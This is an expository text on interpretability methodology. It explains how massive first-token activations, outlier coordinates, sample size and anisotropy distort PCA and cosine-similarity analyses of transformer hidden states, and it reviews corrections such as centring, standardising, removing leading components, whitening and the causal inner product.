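
### The first token

A massive activation at the first token can determine the first component almost by itself. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran PCA on the middle layers of ten models, using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The first component accounted for between 70% (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance. In Llama-3.1-8B it accounted for 97%, but only 3% when they excluded the first position of each document. A plot of Llama's first component that includes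 those positions mostly shows the difference between first tokens and all the others.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that a single long vector must have this effect on uncentred data. Let $x_0$ be the first token's hidden state and $M$ its squared length. Let $R$ be the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, and $\theta_i$ the angle between $x_0$ and $x_i$. The largest singular value then satisfies

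$$\sigma_1^2 \;\ge\; M+\alpha R,\qquad \alpha=\frac1R\sum_{i\neq0}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i .$$

This holds because $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest total squared length that any one direction can capture, and the direction of $x_0$ captures the right-hand side. If the first of 1,000 tokens has a hidden state 100 times as long as each of the others, then $M$ is about ten times $R$, and one direction captures at least about 91% of the squared length.

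In the models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested, the first token's length jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the early layers. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the bound nearly matched the measured value. When they removed the first MLP's contribution to this token in Llama 3 8B, the token's length stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' lengths. The entropy of the squared singular values, which is low when one direction dominates, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

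Centring hardly helps here. The long vector occurs once in 1,000 tokens, so it moves the mean by only about a thousandth of its length. Dropping the first position works better, whether it holds an ordinary token or the special marker that many models expect at the start of a text. When Ning and colleagues fed LLaMA each token of its vocabulary alone, and so in first position, the vast majority produced very long hidden states.

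The lengths of the remaining vectors are still worth checking. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first component held 99.7% of the variance even after Delisle and Tan had excluded the first position. Before training SAEs, they instead subtracted the component itself, replacing $x$ with $x-(x\cdot v_1)v_1$. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important features that recurred in another training run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Their SAEs add the component back at the end because the model still needs it.

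### Centring and standardising

A large coordinate that is present at every token needs different treatment. In the running example, the last coordinate has a mean of 50 and a variance of 100, so its average square is $50^2+100=2{,}600$, out of an expected squared length of 3,599 for the whole vector. Centring removes the 2,500 that comes from the mean. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation, which gives all 1,000 coordinates equal variance.

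| Preparation | Share held by the large coordinate | Share of the leading component if one first rotates the data at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 72% |
| Centred | 9% | 9% |
| Centred and standardised | 0.1% | about 8% |

Without centring, the first component mostly points towards the mean and shows little about how tokens differ. Ning and colleagues still skip centring, to keep the origin in place. That makes sense for studying directions from the origin, but the resulting percentages are shares of squared length and are not comparable with shares of variance from a centred analysis.

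The last row of the table is a reason to be cautious about standardising, which rescales the stored coordinates one by one and so makes the components depend on the stored axes. After a random rotation, every coordinate in the example has a standard deviation of roughly 1.05, so dividing by it changes little and the large direction remains.

Standardising therefore makes sense if one regards the large coordinates as by-products of the optimiser, which, like standardising, acts along the stored axes. However, standardising also gives a coordinate that hardly varies the same weight as the others, even though its variation may be mostly noise.

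Dropping the first position before calculating means and standard deviations keeps extreme values there from distorting the scaling. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 at ordinary tokens and a value of 1,000 at the first of every 1,000 tokens, its overall standard deviation is about 32. Dividing by 32 would shrink the differences between ordinary tokens along that coordinate.

### Sample size and unstable components

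Centred data from $n$ tokens can vary in at most $n-1$ directions, so PCA on 200 hidden states of width 4,096 yields at most 199 components with nonzero variance. Having more tokens than coordinates does not guarantee reliable results. Suppose 1,000 independent coordinates each have a true variance of 1. With 10,000 independent tokens, the estimated variances of the components will run from about 1.7 down to about 0.5. A plot of them would slope smoothly downwards and look like structure, although the true variance is the same in every direction. With a million tokens, the range narrows to between 0.94 and 1.06.

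Tokens from the same passage resemble one another, so the effective sample is smaller than the token count. Ten thousand tokens from 20 documents provide much less information than 10,000 from separate documents.

The directions of the components can be less reliable than their variances. Consider the covariance matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.00&0.01\\0.01&0.99\end{pmatrix}.$$

Without the off-diagonal terms, the leading axis would be the first coordinate. With them, it turns by an angle $\theta$ given by

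$$\tan2\theta=\frac{2\times0.01}{1.00-0.99}=2,$$

which is about 32 degrees. A covariance of 0.01 is tiny, and it is also roughly the sampling error when one estimates the covariance of two unrelated coordinates of unit variance from 10,000 tokens. Noise alone could turn the axis this far. If the first variance were 2.00 instead of 1.00, the same covariance would turn it by only 0.6 degrees.

In general, a small error $E$ in the covariance matrix tilts component $i$ towards component $j$ by about $E_{ij}/(\lambda_i-\lambda_j)$ radians, where $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$ are their variances. Components with nearly equal variances can therefore mix freely, while their span, the set of all their combinations, stays put as long as a clear gap separates it from the rest. With variances of 10, 1.00, 0.99 and 0.1, the plane of the second and third components is reliable but the two axes inside it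 are not. A label such as "the tense axis" for component 2 would then describe one arbitrary direction in a plane. (Singular vectors of weight matrices have the same weakness when their singular values are close.)

One can check for this by splitting the corpus in half by document, computing the first $k$ components of each half, and putting them in the columns of $V_A$ and $V_B$. The singular values of $V_A^\top V_B$ are the cosines of the angles between the two column spans. If the cosines are all close to 1 but the individual components don't match, one should interpret the $k$ components together.

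The sign of a component is arbitrary even when its direction is stable. If $v$ is a direction of greatest variance, so is $-v$, and which one the software returns depends on details of the algorithm. Flipping the component flips every token's score but leaves the product $(x\cdot v)v$ unchanged. If French text scores high and English text low, it is meaningful that they lie at opposite ends, but which one scores high is arbitrary. Projecting $-v$ onto the vocabulary instead of $v$ swaps the most promoted and most suppressed tokens. Components from several runs may cancel when averaged unless their signs are aligned first.

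### How many components to keep

Three common rules give very different answers for the running example after centring:

- Looking for a gap in the variances gives 1 component, since the first has a variance of 100 and all the others have 1.
- The participation ratio, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, counts how many equally strong components would produce the same concentration of variance. It gives about 110.
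- Keeping enough components for 95% of the variance gives 946.

None of these is wrong, but "the effective dimensionality is 110" is a strange way to describe data with one strong direction and 999 equal ones. Without the strong direction, the participation ratio would be 999 instead of 110.

A threshold on explained variance is especially misleading when one component dominates. In Llama's middle layer with the first token included, a single component explains more than 95% of the variance. Delisle and Tan derive that if the first component holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and a method reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported unexplained share. For Qwen-2.5-7B that factor is around 890. Their SAEs explained 99.96% of its total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. The same arithmetic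 applies to a PCA reconstruction, so it is better to report explained variance both with and without the first component.

Another check is to shuffle each coordinate's values independently across the tokens and run PCA again. Shuffling preserves each coordinate's distribution but destroys the relations between coordinates, so a component with more variance than its counterpart in the shuffled data reflects a pattern that several coordinates share. In the running example, the component with variance 100 would reappear after shuffling because it is a single stored coordinate.

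### Position in the text

In some models, token position accounts for much of the variation in hidden states. Song and Zhong isolated it by writing the hidden state at position $t$ of text $c$ as

$$h_{c,t}=\mu+\text{pos}_t+\text{ctx}_c+\text{resid}_{c,t},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\text{pos}_t$ is the average deviation at position $t$ over all texts, $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average deviation in text $c$ over all positions, and the last term is what remains. They calculated these terms from about 6,400 sequences per model. The position vectors occupied roughly 8 to 13 dimensions in GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM, Llama 2 and a small model trained on Shakespeare. Plotted along their leading components, they formed smooth and often spiral curves.

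Position affects hidden states more strongly in some models than in others. Song and Zhong divide the largest singular value of the position vectors by that of the centred hidden states. Averaged over layers, this ratio was 0.84 for GPT-2 on web text but only 0.07 to 0.21 for Llama 2, depending on the text. The ratio compares one direction from each set, so it is not a share of variance, and a first-token hidden state with an extremely large norm would raise it if left in the data. The difference is still plausible, because GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, whereas Llama 2 encodes position inside attention and adds no position vector to the residual stream.

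Ning and colleagues saw a similar contrast. In GPT-2, all 15 pairings of the first six components showed a position pattern. In LLaMA-7B, the leading components showed a tail of early positions running into a dense cloud, and the later ones showed no pattern. The researchers could not tell whether the tail came from the position encoding or from hidden states becoming more alike as they draw on more preceding text.

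The spiral shape is weak evidence about how the model computes. Song and Zhong prove that if the similarity between position vectors changes smoothly from one position to the next, a few slow cosine waves can approximate all the similarities. Plotting slow waves against each other produces arcs and spirals. The smoothness is more informative than the spiral. It persisted when they fed BLOOM random tokens but was missing from a small transformer trained on addition.

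They also report that position and topic lie in nearly orthogonal directions, which would help PCA separate them. In GPT-2 and BERT, the average cosine similarity between the two sets was about 0.05 or less. In BLOOM and Llama 2, it was between 0.15 and 0.32, above the random baseline of about 0.1, so the claim fits those models less well.

### The coming prediction and the path through the layers

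In one informal experiment with the smallest GPT-2, a single direction explained about 88% of the variance across layers in the hidden state for one prediction. Projecting that direction onto the vocabulary gave the model's final prediction about 77% of the time. The experimenter offered this as weak evidence that hidden states are early versions of the output.

The growth of the residual stream explains much of this result. Its vectors get longer with depth, so the direction of greatest variance runs roughly from the cluster of early states to the final one. The final state produces the model's prediction, so a direction that points towards it will often have the same top token, even if the middle layers contain no trace of that token. Leaving out the last few layers would make the test more informative.

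In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) studied the paths that hidden states take through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the last token's hidden state in 1,000 Wikipedia passages at 64 points, before every attention block and every MLP, and ran one PCA on all the vectors together. Using only last tokens avoids the first token, whose vector is unusually long. They subtracted a single mean for all layers, so the leading components describe movement between layers. Along the first two components, the passages followed a consistent curved path. Fewer components explained the same share of variance in later layers than in early ones.

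Chance would also produce a curved path. In a space with many more dimensions than steps, the first principal component of a long random walk explains about 61% of its variance and the second about 15%, and plotting one against the other gives a smooth parabola. The residual stream is a running sum, like a random walk, so we should expect some of the same curvature. The similarity of the paths across 1,000 different passages is more informative. The result about later layers also has a simpler possible explanation, because PCA on pooled layers fits the longest vectors best, and those come from the later layers.

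The unreviewed preprint *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) compares hidden states from different prompts at the same layer. It argues that the residual stream has a privileged structure tied to content rather than to fixed coordinates. The method removes the direction of the predicted token's unembedding vector from the hidden states, then sorts what remains by its variance across prompts. In the models tested, that unembedding vector lay 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variance, averaged across layers.

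In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is typically about 89 degrees from a given axis. The angles of 84 to 87 degrees that Guda calls striking correspond to cosines of about 0.05 to 0.10, several times the typical random value, so the prediction is if anything closer to the main axes than a random direction would be. These angles are also consistent with the 77% match, because the predicted token changes across prompts and one component cannot point towards every predicted token.

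Guda also found that the most variable group of directions had an effective dimensionality of about 4 in ten instruction-tuned models, regardless of their width. The prompts were 14 groups of short questions, each in 16 wordings. The averages of 14 groups can differ in at most 13 directions in a model of any size, so the prompts partly explain the low number. On a more varied set of 96 story openings, the effective dimensionality was 13.6. Guda's follow-up experiments also support this explanation, since adding different items raised the dimensionality, while rewording the same items barely changed it.

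Some of the stronger evidence in the posts is that hidden states cluster more tightly along the most variable directions. Removing the prediction direction before running PCA strengthens this pattern. But Guda points out that the comparison needs another control that removes some other token's direction instead, because the pattern might have nothing to do with the prediction.

### Factored structure in small trained models

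When the training data is artificial, researchers can calculate in advance how many components to expect. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated text from five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, every process emits a symbol, and the five symbols together form one token, which gives a vocabulary of 432 tokens plus a start marker. The text does not show that each token has five parts.

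To predict the next token well, a model must track what the text so far implies about each process. If the model treats the processes separately, this takes two numbers per process, or 10 dimensions. Tracking every combination jointly would take $3^5-1=242$ dimensions, and 95% of the variance would lie in 135 of them.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a residual stream of width 120. At the start of training, it took about 100 principal components to capture 95% of the variance. By the end it took 11, close to the number predicted for separate tracking. A model four times as wide gave similar results, so limited width doesn't explain the small number.

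They then looked for each process's own directions by varying one process while holding the other four fixed, centring the resulting hidden states and running PCA on them. The five sets of directions needed 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so the sets barely overlapped. The first two components for each process became close to orthogonal to those for the others.

The separation appeared even when it made predictions worse. In some runs, Shai and colleagues replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones, which created dependencies that separate tracking cannot represent. The hidden states still contracted to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps and expanded later if the noise was strong.

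This is the clearest case of PCA recovering the structure of the data, but it recovered only the number of dimensions and the plane belonging to each process. To see the pattern inside each plane, Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the known state of the processes. They could also vary one process at a time, which has no straightforward equivalent for ordinary text because nobody knows the underlying processes.

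With simpler data, a similarly small number of components holds most of the variance. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), small transformers learned a single process of a type that Shai and colleagues also used. The first three components held between 89% and 99% of the variance, depending on the process's settings and the point in the network. The first component alone held between 41% and 96%.

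### High variance and importance

PCA ranks directions by how much the hidden states vary along them, without accounting for what the next layer does with those states. Suppose hidden states have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and the next layer multiplies the first component by 0.01 and the second by 1. The first then contributes a variance of 0.01 to the layer's output, while the second contributes 100 times as much, even though PCA ranks it far lower.

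A component can also be essential to the model while carrying almost no information about the text. Massive activations hardly depend on the input, yet zeroing just a few of the largest makes a model's performance collapse, as *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) notes. The first component of an unfiltered middle layer may therefore matter a great deal to the model but show little more than the difference between the first token and the rest.

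Rare features present the opposite problem. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000 and adds 10 to a direction in which hidden states otherwise have a standard deviation of 1. The feature is unmistakable when active, but it adds only about 0.01 to the variance. Even with a million tokens, sampling noise among 1,000 directions of equal variance is larger than that, so PCA is unlikely to give this feature its own axis.

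Variance is a useful guide to which directions to examine, because a direction along which hidden states never vary cannot distinguish one input from another. Testing whether the model uses a component requires intervening on it.

### Why components blend features

Even common features may not get components of their own. Suppose a model stores "this text is in French" and "this word has an accent" along two orthogonal directions $a$ and $b$, with equal variance and a positive correlation $\rho$. Their covariance matrix is

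$$\begin{pmatrix}1&\rho\\\rho&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and its components are $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$, with variances $1+\rho$ and $1-\rho$. The first combines the two features and the second contrasts them. This holds for any $\rho$ above zero, so even a slight correlation produces an even blend. Unequal variances weaken the effect. If the first feature has a variance of 4 and the correlation is 0.5, the leading component lies about 17 degrees from $a$.

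Features of real text are often correlated, and components that matched them one for one would have correlated scores, which PCA rules out.

When there are many sparse features, principal components mix them even if the features are independent. Suppose 5,000 equally strong features point in random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Chance overlaps between their directions give the leading component about twice the average variance. Its typical cosine similarity with a feature is about 0.046, compared with 0.032 for a direction picked at random. The component is therefore a mixture of thousands of features, each contributing only slightly, and its highest-scoring tokens would probably suggest either no theme or a misleading one.

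SAEs can learn separate directions for such features, and Delisle and Tan compared them with PCA at the same number of active coefficients. With 64 coefficients per hidden state, the SAEs left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained, less than either PCA with its 64 leading components or an adaptive version of PCA. But the SAEs had an advantage because they could draw their 64 directions from a dictionary with four entries for every dimension of the residual stream.

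## Comparing hidden states without being misled by a few coordinates

Many claims about hidden states are claims about similarity, for instance that two words have similar vectors or that a principal component resembles a value vector. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal ones and −1 for opposite ones. Rotating the axes preserves all lengths and angles, and with them all cosines and Euclidean distances. For measuring similarity, the standard basis and the complete set of principal components are therefore equivalent.

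In practice, the cosine between two hidden states may differ between principal components and raw coordinates, because PCA software subtracts the mean before it rotates, and subtracting the mean changes the cosine. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) classifies measures by the transformations that leave them unchanged. Cosine stays the same when all the vectors are rotated or multiplied by the same number, but changes when the same vector is added to all of them. Euclidean distance is unchanged by rotation and addition, but changes with multiplication. The cosine of centred vectors is unchanged by all three.

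The choice of axes matters only when we treat coordinates separately. For example, the results depend on the axes if we keep only the first 50 coordinates, divide each coordinate by its own standard deviation, set small values to zero, or compare only ranks or signs.

### How similar unrelated directions are

Take a fixed unit vector $u$ and a random unit vector $v$ in $d$ dimensions. If we rotate both so that $u$ lies along the first axis, their cosine is $v_1$, the first coordinate of $v$. Its distribution is symmetric about 0, so its mean is 0. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each square averages $1/d$. The cosine of two unrelated directions therefore has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.032 for 1,000 dimensions and 0.016 for 4,096.

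In high dimensions, small cosines are more informative than they look. In a plane, 94% of random pairs have a cosine above 0.1 in magnitude, but in 1,000 dimensions only about one pair in 600 does. A cosine found by searching through many pairs is weaker evidence. Among a million random pairs in 1,000 dimensions, the highest cosine is typically around 0.15.

The formula assumes that vectors spread evenly over all the dimensions, which vectors from real models rarely do. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) looks for places in Llama where one layer partly undoes what the previous layer wrote, which shows up as a negative cosine between the two layers' contributions to the residual stream. The cutoff is −0.1. If the contributions pointed in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, that would be more than six standard deviations from zero. But each layer's contributions cluster in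 roughly 500 to 800 dimensions, so the paper instead measures a baseline by comparing adjacent layers' contributions at different tokens. Those cosines have a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, about the same spread as random directions in 940 dimensions. The cutoff is about three standard deviations from that mean, which is still good evidence, but much less extreme than the formula gives.

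For centred data there is a rough correction. If the principal components have variances $\lambda_i$, the spread of the cosine is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}{\sum_i\lambda_i},$$

which is one over the square root of the participation ratio. In the running example, the participation ratio of 110 gives a spread of about 0.095. The exact value is nearer 0.085, because vectors with an extreme value in the last coordinate are also longer, and dividing by the length partly compensates.

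Before centring, two independent vectors in the example have an expected dot product of $50\times50=2{,}500$ and an expected squared length of 3,599 each, so their cosine averages just under 0.70 even though they share only a large last coordinate. The cosine's standard deviation is about 0.07, and nearly all of that variation also comes from the last coordinate. If you delete that coordinate and recompute the cosines, the new values explain only about 2% of the variance in the old ones.

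### From a narrow cone to a few coordinates

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) made high similarity between unrelated words a topic of its own. The paper measured the average cosine between randomly chosen words in ELMo, a language model from before transformers became dominant, and in two early transformers, BERT and GPT-2. Its sentences came from a set of similarity benchmarks, in which many words appear in several contexts. The average was above zero in every layer of every model except ELMo's input layer. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh pictured this anisotropy as a narrow cone that contains all the hidden states.

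The same cosine similarity can support opposite conclusions, depending on how similar unrelated words are. Suppose one word's vectors in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If unrelated words average 0, context barely affects the word's vector, but if they average 0.99, the word's vectors differ from one another more than those of random words do. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for random pairs in the same layer from each similarity. After this subtraction, occurrences of the same word became less alike in higher layers of all three models.

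The cone suggests something about the space as a whole, but the average cosine can be high because of a single coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, separated the two cases by splitting the cosine into one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(x,y)=\sum_i\frac{x_iy_i}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}.$$

Each coordinate's contribution to the cosine similarity was averaged over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, a transformer from 2019, one coordinate out of 768 contributed 99.6% of an average cosine of 0.98. In the last layer of GPT-2, three coordinates contributed 97% of an average of 0.89. Word2vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word a fixed vector, had averages of 0.13 and 0.10, and no coordinate contributed more than about a tenth of the average.

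Cosine can still be useful when its average is high. If a coordinate is large but constant, it raises all the cosines, and the remaining coordinates still determine which pairs are more alike. So Timkey and van Schijndel also deleted the leading coordinates and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. The table shows the share of variance explained, $r^2$.

| Model and layer | 1 coordinate deleted | 3 deleted |
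|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, last layer | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, second-to-last layer | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, last layer | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, last layer | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Word2vec | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In XLNet, a single coordinate determined almost entirely which tokens counted as similar, as in the running example. In the static input embeddings of GPT-2, BERT and XLNet, deleting coordinates made almost no difference. The dominant coordinates were particularly sensitive to full stops and to the first position. They affected the cosine more than the models' predictions, which hardly changed when these coordinates were set to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet. Macocco and colleagues found a larger effect in Pythia-12B.

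Rotating the axes changes how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine, even though the total stays the same. After a random rotation of the running example, the average cosine of 0.70 would seem to come from the whole space, although a single direction would still be responsible. In Timkey and van Schijndel's models, that direction happened to lie close to a stored axis, which made the problem visible. One can also choose axes that make the contributions informative. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) uses independent component analysis, which looks for axes along which the data are statistically independent. Each vector has only a few large entries on these axes, so a high cosine breaks down into a few shared meanings. The paper also derives a test for which terms are larger than expected by chance.

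### Recent models

Modern models have the same high baseline. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured 21 base models with up to 14 billion parameters, including the Qwen3 family and SmolLM3. In the layers compared, random pairs of hidden states had average cosines between 0.86 and 0.99.

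Holmström and colleagues asked how far a model uses the same representations for different languages, and two ways of measuring this gave opposite answers. One method, from earlier work, keeps enough principal components to explain 98% of the variance, fits a cluster to each language and counts the tokens that fit another language's cluster better than their own. In Qwen3, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM models, two components were enough to reach 98% in the layer with the highest score. Holmström and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to recognise a token's language. The classifiers did no better than chance on the components the method kept, but were right 96% to 99% of the time on the directions it discarded. The method made the languages look thoroughly mixed because it had removed nearly everything that distinguished them.

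The other method uses cosine in the full space to find each token's five nearest neighbours, then records how often they come from other languages. Across the 21 models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well training on English tasks carried over to other languages, compared with 0.52 for the clustering method. Centring changed the score by only 0.003 on average. So although an average cosine of 0.99 makes the raw values hard to interpret, the ranking of neighbours can still be useful. The correlation with transfer doesn't prove that the neighbour method measures sharing correctly, since the model families also differ in training data and architecture.

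Whether the similarity ranking changes depends on how much the large directions vary. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models that turn sentences into vectors, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. It scored each measure by its rank correlation with human or benchmark judgements on seven datasets. In ten models, no coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, and the best alternative beat cosine by a negligible 0.001. In the other nine, mostly language models not trained for similarity, cosine scored only 0.324 and the best alternative scored 0.055 higher. This gain had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of variance in the largest coordinate, compared with 0.69 for the average cosine of random pairs. We would expect this if a constant shared direction is mostly harmless while a variable one disrupts the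 ranking.

Replacing the largest coordinate with the first principal component gave nearly the same correlation, 0.94. The choice of axes therefore hardly matters for diagnosing this problem.

Sentence vectors have another problem because people often compute them by averaging hidden states over tokens. If the first token's hidden state is 1,000 times as long as the others, it dominates an average over 30 tokens. Any two sentences that start with the same special marker would then have a cosine similarity above 0.99, whatever their meaning. Excluding the first position from the average avoids this.

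### What each correction removes

The table compares the common corrections on the running example. The second column gives the mean and standard deviation of the cosine for unrelated pairs, and the third gives the same after a random rotation of the data. For the last column, we assume two related vectors with a correlation of 0.2 across the 999 ordinary coordinates, and give the number of standard deviations by which their expected similarity exceeds the baseline on the stored axes.

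| Correction | Unrelated pairs, stored axes | Unrelated pairs, rotated axes | Related pair above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 ± 0.07 | 0.70 ± 0.07 | 0.9 |
| Centring | 0 ± 0.085 | 0 ± 0.085 | 2.2 |
| Centring and standardising | 0 ± 0.032 | 0 ± 0.08 | 6.3 |
| Centring and removing the first component | 0 ± 0.032 | 0 ± 0.032 | 6.3 |
| Whitening | 0 ± 0.032 | 0 ± 0.032 | 6.3 |
| Rank correlation | 0.003 ± 0.032 | 0.68 ± 0.07 | 6 |

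Without correction, the related pair does not stand out from the unrelated ones. Centring, which here means subtracting the average hidden state over many tokens, brings the average to zero but leaves the outlier's variance, so it recovers only part of the difference. Pearson correlation subtracts the mean of a vector's own coordinates, which has almost no effect here because that mean is only 0.05. Parupudi likewise found that Pearson correlation and cosine ranked pairs almost identically in all 19 models.

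Standardising and rank correlation work coordinate by coordinate, and they succeed only because the outlier lies on a stored axis. Rank correlation replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector. On the stored axes, the outlier becomes the highest of 1,000 ranks and contributes almost nothing. On rotated axes, the shared direction raises some coordinates and lowers others, the same ones in every vector, so the ranks agree and the correlation is nearly as high as the raw cosine.

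Removing principal components works whatever axes the vectors are written in. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) proposed it for word vectors such as Word2vec and GloVe. The method subtracts the mean, then projects out about $d/100$ of the leading components for vectors of length $d$, which is 3 for length 300. On the SimLex benchmark, this raised GloVe's rank correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.41 to 0.45. It usually helped on other benchmarks too, but GloVe's score on one fell from 0.77 to 0.74.

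Mu and Viswanath found that the top two components largely encoded how common a word is, so deleting them makes sense for comparing meanings but not for studying word frequency. In hidden states, the leading components may instead contain token position, as they do in GPT-2. Parupudi found that removing the top ten components from the nine models with concentrated variance raised cosine's score from 0.324 to 0.417, more than switching to the best alternative measure did. Removing ten random directions barely changed the alternatives' advantage, so cosine's disadvantage came specifically from the leading directions. In the ten other models, removing the top ten lowered cosine's score by 0.014, presumably because those directions carried useful information.

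Timkey and van Schijndel tried several corrections on the same hidden states. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences and compared the similarities of 4,577 word pairs with human ratings. Standardising was the most reliable correction, improving agreement everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Centring alone helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large coordinates also vary widely. Removing seven principal components failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Removing only one worked better in RoBERTa, but no number helped much in GPT-2. Rank correlation improved agreement in every layer of every model, though often by less than the other methods.

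These corrections also changed a conclusion about the models. Earlier studies had found that similarity in the last layers agreed poorly with human judgement, and had inferred that those layers lose general word meaning as they specialise in prediction. After standardising, the last layers agreed with human ratings about as well as the middle ones, so the information had been there but a few coordinates had obscured it. This evidence comes from four small models from 2018 and 2019 and uses averaged word vectors, which are easier to compare than the hidden states of single tokens.

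Whitening goes further than removing components. It rescales every principal component to the same variance:

$$x \mapsto (x-\mu)\,V S^{-1}\sqrt{n-1},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $V$, $S$ and $n$ are as in PCA. The cosine of whitened vectors does not depend on the original axes, or even on how far someone stretched the data along them beforehand. The price, as with standardising, is that directions with almost no variance now count as much as the rest.

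Whitening also needs far more tokens than dimensions. Suppose we whiten 500 hidden states of width 4,096, using only the 499 components with nonzero variance. The whitened vectors are then the rows of $U$ times a constant, and $UU^\top = I - \mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top/n$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The cosine between any two of them is therefore exactly $-1/(n-1)$, or about −0.002, so synonyms, antonyms and unrelated words are all equally far apart. With a few thousand more tokens than dimensions, the effect weakens but remains, so it is better to fit the whitening on one large sample and apply it to another.

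None of the corrections can distinguish nuisance variation from a meaningful feature. The running example assumes that the outlier's variation is meaningless. If that variation instead separated French from English, the last column of the table would look just as good, but the corrected similarities would depend little on the text's language.

### Weighting directions by their effect on the output

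The corrections so far rely on the statistics of the hidden states. Park and others proposed an alternative, the causal inner product, which uses the unembedding matrix. Write $w_t$ for the column of $W_U$ that belongs to token $t$, so that the token's logit is $xw_t$. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, one can choose any invertible matrix $A$ and any constant vector $\bar w$ and replace

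$$w_t \mapsto A(w_t-\bar w),\qquad x\mapsto xA^{-1}.$$

The new logit is $xA^{-1}A(w_t-\bar w)=xw_t-x\bar w$. Every token's logit changes by the same amount, $x\bar w$, which doesn't affect the softmax, so the output probabilities stay the same. But the angles between hidden states change, so the output probabilities alone don't determine which angles are right, and choosing $A$ requires a further principle.

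Park and others want concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical number, to be orthogonal. Their choice of $A$ whitens the unembedding vectors, so that their covariance over the vocabulary is the identity matrix. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance before whitening, the dot product of two hidden states becomes $x\Sigma y^\top$, which is the covariance, over all tokens in the vocabulary, between the logits that $x$ produces and those that $y$ produces. The corresponding cosine is the correlation between the two lists of logits. Two hidden states therefore count as similar if they promote and suppress the same tokens.

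The construction also settles how to compare linear probes with steering vectors. A probe reads a concept from the hidden state by taking a dot product, whereas a steering vector adds the concept to the hidden state. Both are lists of $d$ numbers, but Yao and colleagues point out that they transform differently. If the hidden states become $xM$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $vM$, while a probe (written as a column $w$) must become $M^{-1}w$ to give the same readings. The ordinary cosine between the two therefore changes under a general $M$ and has no fixed meaning. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, says the purpose of the causal inner product is to treat probing and steering in a unified way.

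Comparing hidden states using the unembedding covariance is best suited to the last layer. A middle layer's hidden states mostly act through later attention blocks and MLPs, which apply other matrices to the residual stream. The covariance also weights rare and common tokens equally. The comparison still needs a baseline. In the last layers that Macocco and colleagues studied, some outlier coordinates raise the logits of common words by a nearly constant amount. Lists of logits from unrelated texts would share this pattern and correlate for that reason alone.

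### Where the cosine is arbitrary

A cosine can be meaningless even when no outlier dominates it, if training doesn't determine the angles between vectors. Suppose a recommender system represents two films as $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and predicts a user's rating from the dot product of the user's vector with the film's. The films have a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every film by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 3, all the predictions stay the same, but the films become $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, with a cosine of 0.8.

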